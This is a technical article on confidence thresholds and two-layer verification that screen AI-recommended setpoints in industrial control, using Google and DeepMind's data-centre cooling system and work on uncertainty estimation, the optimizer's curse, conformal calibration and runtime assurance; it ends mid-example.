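# Confidence thresholds and two-layer verification for AI-recommended actions in critical infrastructure

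## What the confidence gate and the two verification layers do

Confidence thresholds and two-layer verification screen the actions that an AI system recommends for physical equipment, such as a cooling plant, a power network or a chemical plant, before the equipment carries them out. A confidence threshold removes actions whose effects the AI's model cannot predict well enough. Two-layer verification checks an action against limits that are separate from the model, once where the AI runs and once at the site. A well-documented example of both is the system that Google and its AI company DeepMind built to cool Google's data centres and announced in August 2018.

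### Levels of industrial control

The US standards agency NIST, in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology, defines it as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. NIST's examples include industrial controls, building automation and transport systems. Plants that use this technology have more than one level of control.

The lowest level consists of closed loops, one for each piece of equipment or each quantity. Each loop holds a measurement at a target value, called the setpoint. For instance, a chiller, which is a refrigeration machine that cools water, has a setpoint for the water's temperature. If the setpoint is 44°F and the water leaves at 46°F, the chiller works harder until the temperature comes down. The loop does not check whether 44°F is a sensible target.

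Supervisory control chooses the setpoints and turns machines on and off. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how supervisory control in a chiller plant usually follows a fixed set of programmed rules, which engineers derive from experience and basic physics. It is hard to write rules that come close to the optimum in all conditions, because there are an enormous number of possible setpoint combinations and the best one changes with the weather and the load.

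Safety systems are separate from both levels. They shut equipment down when a measurement reaches a dangerous value, whatever the setpoints are, and they have their own safety standards. Course notes by LMU (2026) that summarise the NIST guide list these "safety instrumented systems" separately from the controllers that run the process.

The AI makes its recommendations at the supervisory level. It proposes setpoints, the control loops hold them, and the shutdown equipment stays in place. The AI therefore doesn't operate individual valves and compressors, but the loops will hold a bad setpoint if the AI proposes one. Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries signed *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security. The risks the document names at the outset include process models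 that drift over time and actions that bypass safety processes.

### From recommendations to direct control

Google's work began with prediction. Gao (2014), in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, trained a neural network on operating data to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. The average error was 0.004, or about 0.4 percent at a PUE of 1.1. In Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*, Google's Joe Kava insisted at the time that engineers review the recommendations.

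Two years later the recommendations had become a working tool. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe an ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same task, that predicted average future PUE from temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. Two further ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the team could check whether a recommended action would take the data centre outside its operating limits. In a test on a live data centre the energy for cooling fell by 40 percent. The site reached a PUE of 1.06, the lowest in its history, according to Computer Weekly's *Google Deepmind doubles down on AI-led efforts to improve datacentre energy efficiency*. (Trade magazines have since stretched the 40 percent. Data Centre Magazine (2026) attaches it to Google's global fleet.)

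Operators carried out these recommendations by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they learned some good practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to implement. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said in DNV's *Google Enlists Artificial Intelligence to Save Energy* that automation allowed finer actions more often, with fewer mistakes.

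On August 17, 2018, Google and DeepMind announced that the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres, under the operators' supervision. Previously, a person entered each new setting and could refuse it, which was a safeguard nobody had to design. Direct control removed that safeguard. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and software has to screen each one.

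### One five-minute cycle

In each cycle, thousands of sensors send a snapshot of the cooling plant to the AI in the cloud. Neural networks there predict how different combinations of settings, or actions, would affect future energy use and temperature. Gamble and Gao put the number of potential actions in the billions. The AI calculates a confidence for each action and drops those with low confidence. It then looks for the action with the lowest predicted energy use that also satisfies the safety constraints, and checks that action against a list of constraints that the data-centre operators have defined.

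The cloud sends the chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints. If the action passes, the local system carries it out and the ordinary control loops take over. Five minutes later, the next snapshot goes out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms around this cycle:

- uncertainty estimation, which lets only high-confidence actions through
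- two-layer verification of each action before implementation
- constant communication between the cloud and the physical plant
- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints
- automatic failover to a neutral state if a violation occurs
- smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes
- conventional rules and heuristics as a backup outside AI control
- human override, which takes precedence over any AI action

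Only uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification automatically judge individual actions before they reach the equipment. Together they apply three filters: the confidence gate, the cloud check against the operators' list, and the on-site check. The confidence gate also runs in the cloud, but "two-layer" refers only to the cloud check and the on-site check. Most of the other mechanisms deal with problems after they start. The conventional rules serve as the fallback controller, which takes over when the AI's action is unacceptable or the operators leave AI control. The announcement is less clear about what happens when the on-site check rejects a single action. The plant might keep its previous setpoints for five minutes, or it might switch to the rules immediately.

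### Predictable effects and permitted actions

A confidence gate is a rule that rejects a candidate action when the model is too uncertain about its effects. A verification layer checks whether the action respects stated limits, and is separate from the model that proposed it. Google's wording blurs this distinction slightly. It says the AI calculates its confidence that an action "is a good action", but a model can be confident about an action's effects even when those effects are bad.

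In the commercial-building trials of Luo and colleagues, who call their algorithm similar to Google's, one rule forbade switching a chiller on or off more than once in two hours. Suppose a chiller started an hour ago and the model has ample data on what happens when it stops. The model can then predict the energy saving over the next 15 minutes with great confidence, but stopping the chiller would break the rule. The confidence gate would pass this action, and a verification layer should block it.

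The opposite case, in which an action passes the verification layer but should fail the confidence gate, can arise from gaps in the historical data. A rule-based controller had run the plant and always responded in the same way, so many settings never changed. A cooling-tower setpoint could be anywhere from 40 to 100°F, but the model would have no basis for a prediction at a value in that range that had never been tried.

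Whether it does depends on how the system measures uncertainty. Google has not described the deployed method, but DeepMind patented a plausible one. Evans, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks*, a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, draw several random samples from the historical data (ten, in their example) and train one model on each. For a given action the models produce different predictions of PUE. The system takes the mean of the predictions and their standard deviation, which measures how far the models disagree, and ranks actions by

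score = mean + k × standard deviation

where k is a constant fixed in advance and a low score is better. Invented numbers show the effect. With k = 1, an action with a mean of 1.10 and a deviation of 0.005 scores 1.105. An action with a better mean of 1.09 but a deviation of 0.03 scores 1.12 and loses. For deliberate exploration the system subtracts the term instead, and the order reverses (1.095 against 1.06), so that it tries the less familiar action and collects data on it.

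This method penalises an action when the models disagree about it, but does not exclude it as a gate would. An action with a mean of 1.05 and a deviation of 0.04 scores 1.09 and beats both of the others, although the models disagree about it most. A gate that excluded every action with a deviation above 0.02 would have removed it, however large the predicted saving. According to the 2018 announcement, low-confidence actions are "eliminated from consideration", which suggests a gate, but the patent describes a ranking. The patent does not establish which method ran in the data centres, because a patent can cover designs that its owner never uses.

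Disagreement within an ensemble also captures only part of the uncertainty in a prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant data, as with the untried tower setpoint, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, such as a change in the weather during the next quarter of an hour, and more data cannot remove it. Ten models with plenty of data may agree almost perfectly on an action's average outcome even though the actual outcomes vary widely, and a gate based only on disagreement will pass that action.

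The models in an ensemble can agree about an action's effect even when none of them has learned it. Early versions of the model in the commercial buildings did not use the proposed action and predicted from the state of the plant alone. Their prediction error was still low because the actions in the data had hardly varied. Luo and colleagues do not report how much the ensemble members disagreed at that stage, but several models that all leave out the action could well agree about any action, including untried ones. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

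A gate that works when it is installed can also become unreliable later if operating conditions come to differ from those in the training data. This is called distribution shift, and it happens in cooling plants during normal operation. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as scale and dirt build up, then recover immediately when someone cleans them. Recalibrating a temperature sensor can suddenly shift its readings.

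### What a check can compare with a limit

How much a verification layer can guarantee depends on the kind of limit it checks. An action constraint limits the command itself, such as "The setpoint of this chiller must not exceed 42°F." Software can check it exactly before execution by comparing two numbers. An observation constraint limits a future measurement, such as the highest reading of a certain temperature sensor over the coming period, which must not exceed 45°F. Before execution, a system can only predict that reading and compare the prediction with the limit.

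For observation constraints, then, a check made before execution is no better than the model behind it. The 2016 system made such checks with separate ensembles for temperature and pressure. Gamble and Gao do not specify which kinds of limit the operators' list and the on-site system contained in 2018. A local controller without predictive models could verify commands exactly but could detect a temperature violation only when the sensor reported it. That would explain why the list of eight includes monitoring and failover as well as filters that act before execution.

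Any of the three filters can pass an unsound action or block a sound one. The second error, a false rejection, could have occurred in one of the commercial buildings, where the water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in that pipe, and the AI learned from the data that a chiller setpoint of 47°F would deliver water at 45°F. A verification rule that capped chiller setpoints at 45°F would have looked reasonable but blocked this action for no benefit.

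False acceptance, in which the filter lets a harmful action through, is the more dangerous error. It can happen when no one has written down a limit. Luo and colleagues found that the building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but had great difficulty listing every constraint beforehand in a form that software could use. A second check does not help if both lists omit the same limit. It also does not help against a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several checks at once. If the sensor in the main pipe reads too low, the model, the cloud check and the on-site monitoring may all use the same wrong number.

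Operators can also cause false rejections by writing habits into the list as if they were limits, and Google's experience suggests that this would have blocked actions that save energy. Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* reports Gao's account of the AI suggesting a reduction in the flow of water that carries heat away, where conventional practice was to increase it. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch in the Midwest, the AI changed a plant's settings in a way the operators found counterintuitive, but on closer scrutiny the change proved right for saving energy in those conditions. Both actions surprised people, but a confidence gate has reason to step in only if an action is unfamiliar to the model, which is a separate matter.

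### Reported savings and missing numbers

When direct control launched, cooling efficiency, measured as the energy used for each unit of cooling (kilowatts per ton), was 12 percent better than the historical baseline. Nine months later the improvement was about 30 percent. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period they plot. That explanation is reasonable, but comparing the plants with their own past does not separate the effect of more data from other causes. When performance rose over time in the commercial buildings, Luo and colleagues named software fixes and autumn weather as possible causes alongside better models.

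The companies say they confined the AI to a narrower operating regime than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety, and planned to widen the boundaries as the technology matured. They did not say how much smaller the savings were. The difference between the 40 percent reported in 2016 and the 30 percent reported in 2018 does not measure this, because the 2016 figure is a drop in cooling energy in a test at one live site and the 2018 figure is an average efficiency gain over a historical baseline at several sites.

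The announcement also omits figures on how the filters performed. Gamble and Gao give no confidence threshold, and the patent gives no value for its constant k. They do not report what share of candidate actions the gate removed, how often the cloud check or the on-site check rejected an action that had passed the gate, or how many failovers occurred. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether the on-site check rejected anything in nine months. If it didn't, it may have been redundant, or its limits may have been too loose to matter. The type of controller is also unconfirmed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's cooling system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its decisions from the results of its own actions, pending a public primary source showing that it used this method rather than a form of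 predictive control.

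## Theory: turning a model's uncertainty into a decision to act or not

A confidence gate estimates how uncertain a prediction is, then accepts or rejects the action based on that estimate. The estimate may be too low where the model is most wrong, and the threshold for accepting an action may be unrelated to the harm a mistake would cause.

### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

The members of an ensemble can train on different samples of the data, as in DeepMind's patent, or on the same data from different random starting weights. Either way, they tend to disagree most where data are scarce. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) strengthened this effect for a simulated truck on a motorway. Each of the ten ensemble members added the outputs of two neural networks, one adjusted by training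 and one with fixed random weights. In familiar situations, the adjustable network learns to cancel out the fixed one. In unfamiliar situations it has not learned to do so, and the different fixed networks make the members' predictions diverge.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members works as a safeguard only if the data contain some variety. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, studied ensembles that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. When the record was narrow, for instance when it held only an expert's actions, disagreement alone could be too weak a safeguard, and they had to add a separate penalty on actions outside the record. A cooling plant that has always followed one rule-based controller leaves a similarly narrow record. Ensembles can also be slow to train. An ensemble of 64 separate networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network.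 A design in which the members share most of their weights trained at 88 percent of the single network's speed, but it was unreliable on the harder tasks.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread out of one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen connections during training, which keeps the network from fitting its data too closely. If the random switching continues after training, the same input gives a slightly different output on every pass, and the spread of these outputs serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, used this method for a simulated one-fifth-scale car that steered by camera. They gave the network a second output, σ², for aleatoric uncertainty, and trained it to minimise

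(prediction error)²/σ² + log σ²

A larger σ² shrinks the first term and increases the second. For a given error, the sum is smallest when σ² equals the squared error, so the model learns to output a σ² that tracks the typical size of the errors.

The spread from dropout depends on both the data and the share of connections switched off. Earlier work set this share by hand, while Lee and colleagues let training choose it. Even then, in a task with images of a pole balancing on a cart, the uncertainty grew with the size of an unfamiliar object in the image and was extremely sensitive to the object's colour, so they switched to greyscale. In the driving simulator, the uncertainty rose far later than they wanted. The spread apparently measured how unfamiliar an image was to the network, which is only loosely related to danger.

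A Gaussian process estimates uncertainty without a neural network. It starts from an assumption, called the kernel, about how quickly a quantity can change from one operating point to the next. From this and the measurements so far, it computes a mean and a standard deviation for every operating point. For example, with a single exact measurement at a setpoint of 44°F and a common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 2°F, the standard deviation is zero at 44°F, 80 percent of its starting value at 46°F and 99 percent at 48°F. The standard deviation grows with distance from the data, as a gate requires, but how fast it grows depends on the kernel. If the quantity changes faster in the real plant than assumed, the stated uncertainty is too small.

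Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) applied Gaussian processes to small helicopters in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They acknowledge that the method scales poorly as the number of variables grows. The exact calculation also inverts a matrix with one row for every measurement, which is impractical for anything like the 80 million examples behind Google's system. They also note that, as long as the kernel's settings stay fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. A reading far from the prediction therefore moves the mean but reduces the uncertainty just as much as a reading that agrees with it.

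### Three gate rules

In the rule Hoel, Wolff and Laine chose, each ensemble member estimates an action's value, the total future reward that should follow from it. The gate divides the standard deviation of these estimates by their mean and rejects the action if this ratio, the coefficient of variation, is above a threshold. It then picks the remaining action with the highest mean value, and if none remain, the truck brakes hard. In traffic like that used in training, the ratio settled at around 0.01 for the chosen actions, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.02.

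They then tested the truck in traffic unlike any in its training. In one test, a stopped vehicle blocked its lane, and slower traffic in the next lane left no room to move over. The ensemble gave the highest value to keeping the truck's speed, which would have ended in a collision. Once the stopped vehicle came within sensor range, at 200 metres, the ratio rose above the threshold and the truck braked in time. In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second in the lane the truck was about to enter. The gate correctly blocked the lane change, which had a ratio above 0.025, and allowed the truck to stay in its lane and brake gently, which had a ratio of about 0.015. Both ratios were close to the threshold of 0.02.

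Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, used the same rule for a simulated car at intersections. The rule prevented every collision in 100 test runs that resembled the training runs. It also prevented most collisions when the other vehicles drove at up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training, though the car fell back on emergency braking more often as their speed rose. The threshold was 0.2, ten times as high as on the motorway, because the ratio had averaged 0.04 in familiar traffic and reached 0.15 at the 99th percentile. They left a systematic way of choosing the threshold to future work.

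The tenfold difference probably comes in part from how the two studies scored driving. On the motorway, each second could earn a reward of up to 1, so values could approach 100. At the intersection, the largest reward was a single 1 for crossing. Dividing the same spread by a smaller mean gives a larger ratio, so a threshold set for one system can't be reused in another. The ratio also depends on where the scale has its zero, so the same set of temperatures gives different ratios in Celsius and Kelvin.

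Suppose cooling water must stay at or below 7.0°C. Action A has a predicted temperature of 6.4°C with a standard deviation of 0.1°C and uses 410 kW. Action B has a predicted temperature of 6.5°C with a standard deviation of 0.4°C and uses 380 kW. The fallback controller uses 430 kW. If we applied the relative-spread rule to these temperatures with a threshold of 0.02, A would pass with a ratio of 0.016 and B would fail with 0.062. In Fahrenheit, B has a mean of 43.7°F and a standard deviation of 0.72°F, so its ratio is 0.016 and it would pass, even though nothing about the plant has changed.

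A margin rule avoids this by comparing the prediction with the limit itself. It accepts an action only if

predicted mean + α × standard deviation ≤ limit

where α is a number that the designer picks. With α = 1 the sums are 6.5°C for A and 6.9°C for B. Both pass, and the system chooses B because it uses less power. With α = 2 they are 6.6°C and 7.3°C, so only A passes. The extra caution costs 30 kW. B drops out once α exceeds 1.25 and A once it exceeds 6, at which point the fallback controller takes over.

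A handover rule passes the whole task to another controller when the model's uncertainty is above a threshold. Lee and colleagues did this with their car, using a conventional controller that computes its steering from an explicit model of the vehicle. In the cooling example, if the threshold for the preferred action's deviation were 0.3°C, B's deviation of 0.4°C would trigger a handover, and the plant would lose A's savings as well as B's.

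| Gate rule | Action taken | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Relative spread at most 0.02, in °C | A | 410 kW |
| Relative spread at most 0.02, in °F | B | 380 kW |
| Margin rule, α = 1 | B | 380 kW |
| Margin rule, α = 2 | A | 410 kW |
| Handover if the preferred action's deviation exceeds 0.3°C | fallback | 430 kW |

Handover makes more sense when the uncertainty comes from the situation as a whole, as when a sensor fails, because then none of the model's predictions can be trusted much.

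Lee and colleagues chose their threshold with a search procedure that tried many values and kept those that earned the most reward. Rewarding success alone would have driven the threshold to zero, because the conventional controller was better at the task, so they added a point for every step the learned network was in control. Success earned as many points as the run had steps, which made it worth about as much as keeping the network in control throughout. That balance is reasonable for a simulated car but would be reckless in a chemical plant.

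### A threshold from costs

C. K. Chow showed in 1970 how to derive such a threshold for pattern recognition, where a machine that classifies characters can refuse an unclear one and leave it to a person. Chow's reject rule accepts the machine's best guess only if its probability of being right exceeds a level set by the costs of an error and of a refusal.

The same reasoning works for a plant. Suppose a sound action saves S compared with the fallback controller, a harmful action costs L, and p is the probability of harm. Acting gains (1 − p)S − pL on average. The fallback gains nothing, so acting pays only if

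p < S/(S + L)

With S = 10 and L = 100,000, the threshold is 10/100,010, or about 1 in 10,000.

By this standard, both values of α in the example are far too low. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, an action that barely passes at α = 1 has a 16 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and one that barely passes at α = 2 has a 2.3 percent chance. Reducing the chance to 1 in 10,000 requires α = 3.72. Action B has about an 11 percent chance of exceeding the limit, which is a thousand times too high if every rise above 7.0°C causes the full loss.

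Engineers usually set limits with some room to spare, so not every excursion past a limit does damage. If only one excursion in 100 does damage, the gate can tolerate a 1 percent chance of an excursion, which corresponds to α = 2.33. Someone who knows what the equipment can stand has to provide the one-in-100 figure, because the model can't.

The fallback controller may also be risky; hard braking in traffic is one example. If the fallback's probability of harm is q, the threshold becomes (S + qL)/(S + L). With q at 1 in 10,000, the threshold doubles to about 2 in 10,000. A gate that leaves out q will use the fallback too often.

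An action at Chow's threshold only breaks even on average. A system that acts 288 times a day, each time with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, would lose 100,000 about every 35 days, cancelling its savings. An operator who can't absorb an occasional large loss should set the threshold well below the formula's value.

### Why ten models can't establish 1 in 10,000

If all ten members of an ensemble predict a temperature below the limit, the probability of a violation could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This calculation makes the generous assumption that the members are independent draws from the real range of outcomes. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 members, with none predicting a violation.

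Designers therefore extrapolate from the mean and standard deviation, and the estimated chance of exceeding the limit depends on the shape they assume for the distribution's tail. Action A's mean is six standard deviations below the limit. Under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the limit is about one in a billion. Under a bell curve with heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), it is about 1 in 1,000. If the designer assumes nothing about the shape, the tightest upper bound is 1 in 37. Action A passes the cost threshold only if the designer assumes a normal distribution.

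Ten predictions are too few to show which curve is right. Even the standard deviation is uncertain, since the true value could plausibly be 1.8 times the computed one.

Counting past violations is an alternative, but the resulting estimate is also uncertain. One violation in 20,000 comparable cases gives an estimate of 1 in 20,000, which passes the cost threshold, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 1 in 4,200, which fails. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) warn against relying on single probabilities estimated from data, because the best policy is usually very sensitive to small changes in them. They describe models that use a range of possible probabilities, where the chosen policy is the one that does best in the worst case within that range. For a gate, this means comparing the upper bound with the cost threshold.

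### The optimizer's curse

So far we have considered each action on its own, but in practice the AI compares a huge number of candidates and picks the one with the best prediction. The winner's prediction will be too optimistic on average, even if the predictions as a whole are unbiased, because an action can rank first either by being good or by being overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

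With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the best-looking one seems 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a textbook figure of around two standard deviations for 30 options. The same calculation gives about 4.4 for 100,000 options and about 6.1 for a billion. If 100,000 options would each save 20 kW and the predictions have a standard error of 5 kW, the best-looking one will appear to save about 42 kW. The effect is smaller when errors are correlated, as they are for neighbouring setpoints, because the search then includes fewer independent errors.

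The average disappointment is also smaller when some options are truly better than others, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, their 2006 paper put it at 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed a mistake in their simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. At that separation, the best-looking option is the best one only 73 percent of the time.

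The same effect can also lead the system to break a temperature limit, which is more serious than disappointing savings. Suppose the limit is 7.0°C and 100,000 candidate actions would all bring the water to 7.5°C. If the prediction errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.15°C, about 43 of the candidates will have predictions at or below the limit. If those candidates also use less power than the safe actions, the system will choose one of them. Requiring predictions to be at least one standard deviation below the limit reduces the expected number of false acceptances from 43 to 0.7, and requiring two reduces it to 0.005.

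A gate with a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 per candidate is therefore too weak for a search over 100,000 candidates. If all of them are harmful, keeping the chance of any false acceptance at 1 in 10,000 requires a rate of about one in a billion per candidate, which corresponds to six standard deviations. Assuming that every candidate is harmful is pessimistic, but widening the search always gives the gate more opportunities to fail.

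Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. Suppose savings in a plant average 20 kW, with a standard deviation of 15 kW. One action has an estimated saving of 60 kW with an error of 30 kW, and another has 45 kW with an error of 5 kW. Bayes' rule lowers the first estimate to 28 kW, because its large error makes it weak evidence. It lowers the second only to 42.5 kW, so the second action now ranks higher.

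Penalizing uncertainty has roughly the same effect without requiring a prior. If the system subtracts one standard deviation from each estimate, the scores are 30 and 40, and the second action again ranks first. When all candidates are equally uncertain, the penalty can't change the ranking because it lowers every score by the same amount. But it still lowers the score that the system compares with the fallback controller, so the system will act less often on savings that don't exist.

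Bayes' rule fully corrects the bias only if the prior is right, and a reader of the online essay complained that it isn't obvious which prior to use. In a plant, the history of past actions could provide one. But that history describes the actions the old controller took, and the search is valuable mainly because it finds different ones.

Whether an estimate is worth correcting also depends on what it is used for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, finds that estimating the winner's value accurately and minimising the loss from choosing the wrong option call for different corrections. For the second aim, its analysis agrees with earlier work in which uncorrected estimates do well. Both aims matter in a cooling system. The system can rank actions by their uncorrected energy estimates without much loss, but checking an action against a temperature limit depends on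 the predicted temperature itself, and an overoptimistic prediction for the top-ranked action can let a harmful action through.

### When the members share an error

A penalty on disagreement has no effect on an error that every model in the ensemble makes. Suppose the supply-water sensor read 0.8°C too low throughout the training period. All ten models learn the low readings, so they predict 6.4°C for action A and differ by only 0.1°C, while the water is really at 7.2°C. Adding models doesn't help, because the standard deviation measures how far their predictions are from each other, and the shared error cancels out. The search makes the problem worse because it selects low predictions on which the models agree, and it will find them where the shared error is largest.

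Ghasemipour and colleagues found that a common training method can also reduce an ensemble's caution. In the systems they studied, each member learns the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next step. A popular practice is to train every member using the same cautious value for the next step, calculated as the mean across the members minus the standard deviation. They proved, for idealised, infinitely wide networks, that this can make the final estimate less cautious, even though caution is applied at every step.

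The reason is the order of the calculation. When each member trains towards its own next-step value, its errors carry through all the steps, and the standard deviation is taken at the end. A standard deviation can't be negative, so subtracting it never raises the estimate. Shared training takes the standard deviation at each step first and then adds the results with weights, some of which can be negative. For example, deviations of 1 and 3 with weights of 1 and −0.5 add up to −0.5. Subtracting that total raises the estimate by 0.5, which gives the uncertain action a bonus instead of a penalty.

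The reversal occurred in 221 of 1,000 small random problems. In a harder test, a simulated walking robot had to navigate a maze using only recorded data. Ensembles with shared cautious targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 members. Independently trained ensembles beat the best earlier method at both sizes, although the code for the two kinds of ensemble differed by only two lines.

This fault affects systems that learn long-run values. A model that predicts the next hour's temperature directly from measurements can't have it, because its members have no next-step values to share. The model can still pick up the error from the sensor that reads low. Its members can also all leave out the same input, as happened in early versions of the model that Luo and colleagues later used on real chillers.

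### Checking confidence against new measurements

An error that all members share can show up once the plant responds differently from the prediction. Fisac and colleagues built a gate that works on this principle. Their helicopter learned to fly with a separate safety controller that would take over at the edge of a region they had calculated to be safe. The calculation assumed a bound on forces that the flight model left out, such as wind. When they derived this bound from flight data, they used a Gaussian process and made it wide enough to contain the unknown force with 95 percent probability.

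During the flight, the system keeps updating the probability that the force still lies inside the bound. If new measurements move the estimated force by one standard deviation and its uncertainty stays the same, the probability falls from 95 to 83 percent. A move of two standard deviations lowers it to 48 percent. Once the probability drops below a threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the helicopter is well inside the region that was supposed to be safe. Control returns to the learning system when the probability recovers.

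In one experiment, a fan on the floor started blowing at the helicopter about 45 seconds into the flight. Without the confidence check, the helicopter hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the system detected the discrepancy near the floor and kept the helicopter away from that area. Another flight tested the check on a poor model. After ten seconds of data, the system computed a new bound that was too narrow, which made the safe region too large. The check intervened several times and kept the helicopter from descending until a better model, based on 20 seconds of data, replaced the first.

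These are single demonstrations with one moving axis, and the guarantee behind them covers only the helicopter's current position and speed. A guarantee for the whole safe region would require the joint probability at a great many points, and the cited numerical methods could handle only about 25. The check also needs a few surprising measurements before it can react. That delay may be acceptable for a water temperature, which changes slowly, but opening a breaker in a power network may not leave time for a second reading.

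It also doesn't solve the problem of the bad sensor. If the supply-water sensor read 0.8°C too low during training and still does, predictions and readings agree perfectly despite the error.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration can also use observed errors to set the size of the margin, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution or any other particular distribution. The designer sets aside past cases that the model didn't train on. For each one, the designer subtracts the predicted temperature from the actual temperature and divides by the predicted standard deviation. With 999 cases and a permitted error rate of 1 percent, the designer sorts the results and takes the 990th smallest as α. If α is 3.1, the margin is 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 under a normal distribution.

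The guarantee holds because, if the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 99 percent chance of falling within the first 990. This is true no matter how poor the model is, because a poor model's large errors in the calibration cases lead to a large α.

For a permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 cases, or about 35 days of five-minute cycles. With only that many cases, α is the largest error on record, so one faulty reading can determine it.

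The guarantee is an average over all conditions. A system with a 1 percent error rate could be wrong half the time during the hottest 2 percent of hours and never wrong otherwise. It would meet its target, but nearly all its failures would come when the cooling plant had the least spare capacity.

More seriously, the rank argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable. Feedback control breaks this assumption because each action depends on earlier measurements and changes the next ones. The calibration cases may also come from the old controller, while the new ones come from an AI that chooses different actions. The optimizer's curse adds a further bias, since the AI's search selects an action with an unusually favourable prediction, whose error is likely to rank higher than that of an ordinary past case.

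An adaptive version, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, drops exchangeability and corrects the margin as it goes. Let δ be the permitted error rate and δₜ the rate that the system uses to set its margin at step t. After each step it calculates

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + η(δ − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the actual value exceeded the predicted upper bound and 0 if it didn't, and η is a small step size. An error lowers δₜ and so widens the margin. With δ at 1 percent, it takes 99 steps without an error to undo the effect of one.

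The long-run error rate then approaches δ for any sequence of data, including one that the controller itself influences. After T steps, the error rate differs from δ by at most about 1/(ηT). With η = 0.005 and 10,000 steps, or 35 days, this bound is two percentage points, twice the permitted rate of 1 percent. Reducing the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about two million steps, or 19 years.

The method recovers a long-run average but can't establish whether the next action is safe. It learns from errors only after they happen, which is tolerable if an error leaves water slightly warm but not if it ruptures a vessel. When a gate rejects an action, the system can't observe what that action would have done, so there is no way to check whether its upper bound would have held. If the system counts each rejection as a step without an error, δₜ rises and the margin shrinks while the fallback controller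 is running, even though the model has passed no new test.

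## Theory: what a verification layer can guarantee

The general theory behind verification layers is called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that sits between an unverified controller and the equipment and changes a command only when safety requires it. Its main example is a system on F-16 fighters that predicts a collision with the ground and pulls the aircraft up. In May 2016, at less than 3,000 feet above the ground, the system rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. Such a filter does not depend on how the controller chose its command, so the same design can work for a human pilot or a neural network.

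### Four checks on a filling tank

Suppose a tank overflows when the water rises above 5.0 m. An AI controls the inlet valve, and one step of its action can raise the water by up to 0.2 m. Closing the valve takes two more steps, each of which can also raise the water by up to 0.2 m.

The weakest check is a fixed limit on the command, such as a maximum valve opening of 80 percent. Software can enforce it without a sensor, by rejecting any higher command or reducing it to 80 percent, which is called clamping. But because the check doesn't measure the level, the same command passes at 2 m and at 4.9 m.

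A limit on the rate of change also depends on the previous command. If the opening may change by at most 50 percentage points per step, the valve can't slam shut and send a pressure surge through the pipes. The rate limit still doesn't depend on the water level, and it can make an overflow more likely because closing the valve here takes two steps, from 80 to 30 percent and then to zero. Designers therefore have to decide whether the fallback controller must obey the same rate limit as the AI.

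Even with a limit on the present level, the check can accept an action that leaves the water above the limit one step later. For example, it accepts the action at 4.9 m because the water is still below the limit, but the level can then rise to 5.1 m, which is above it.

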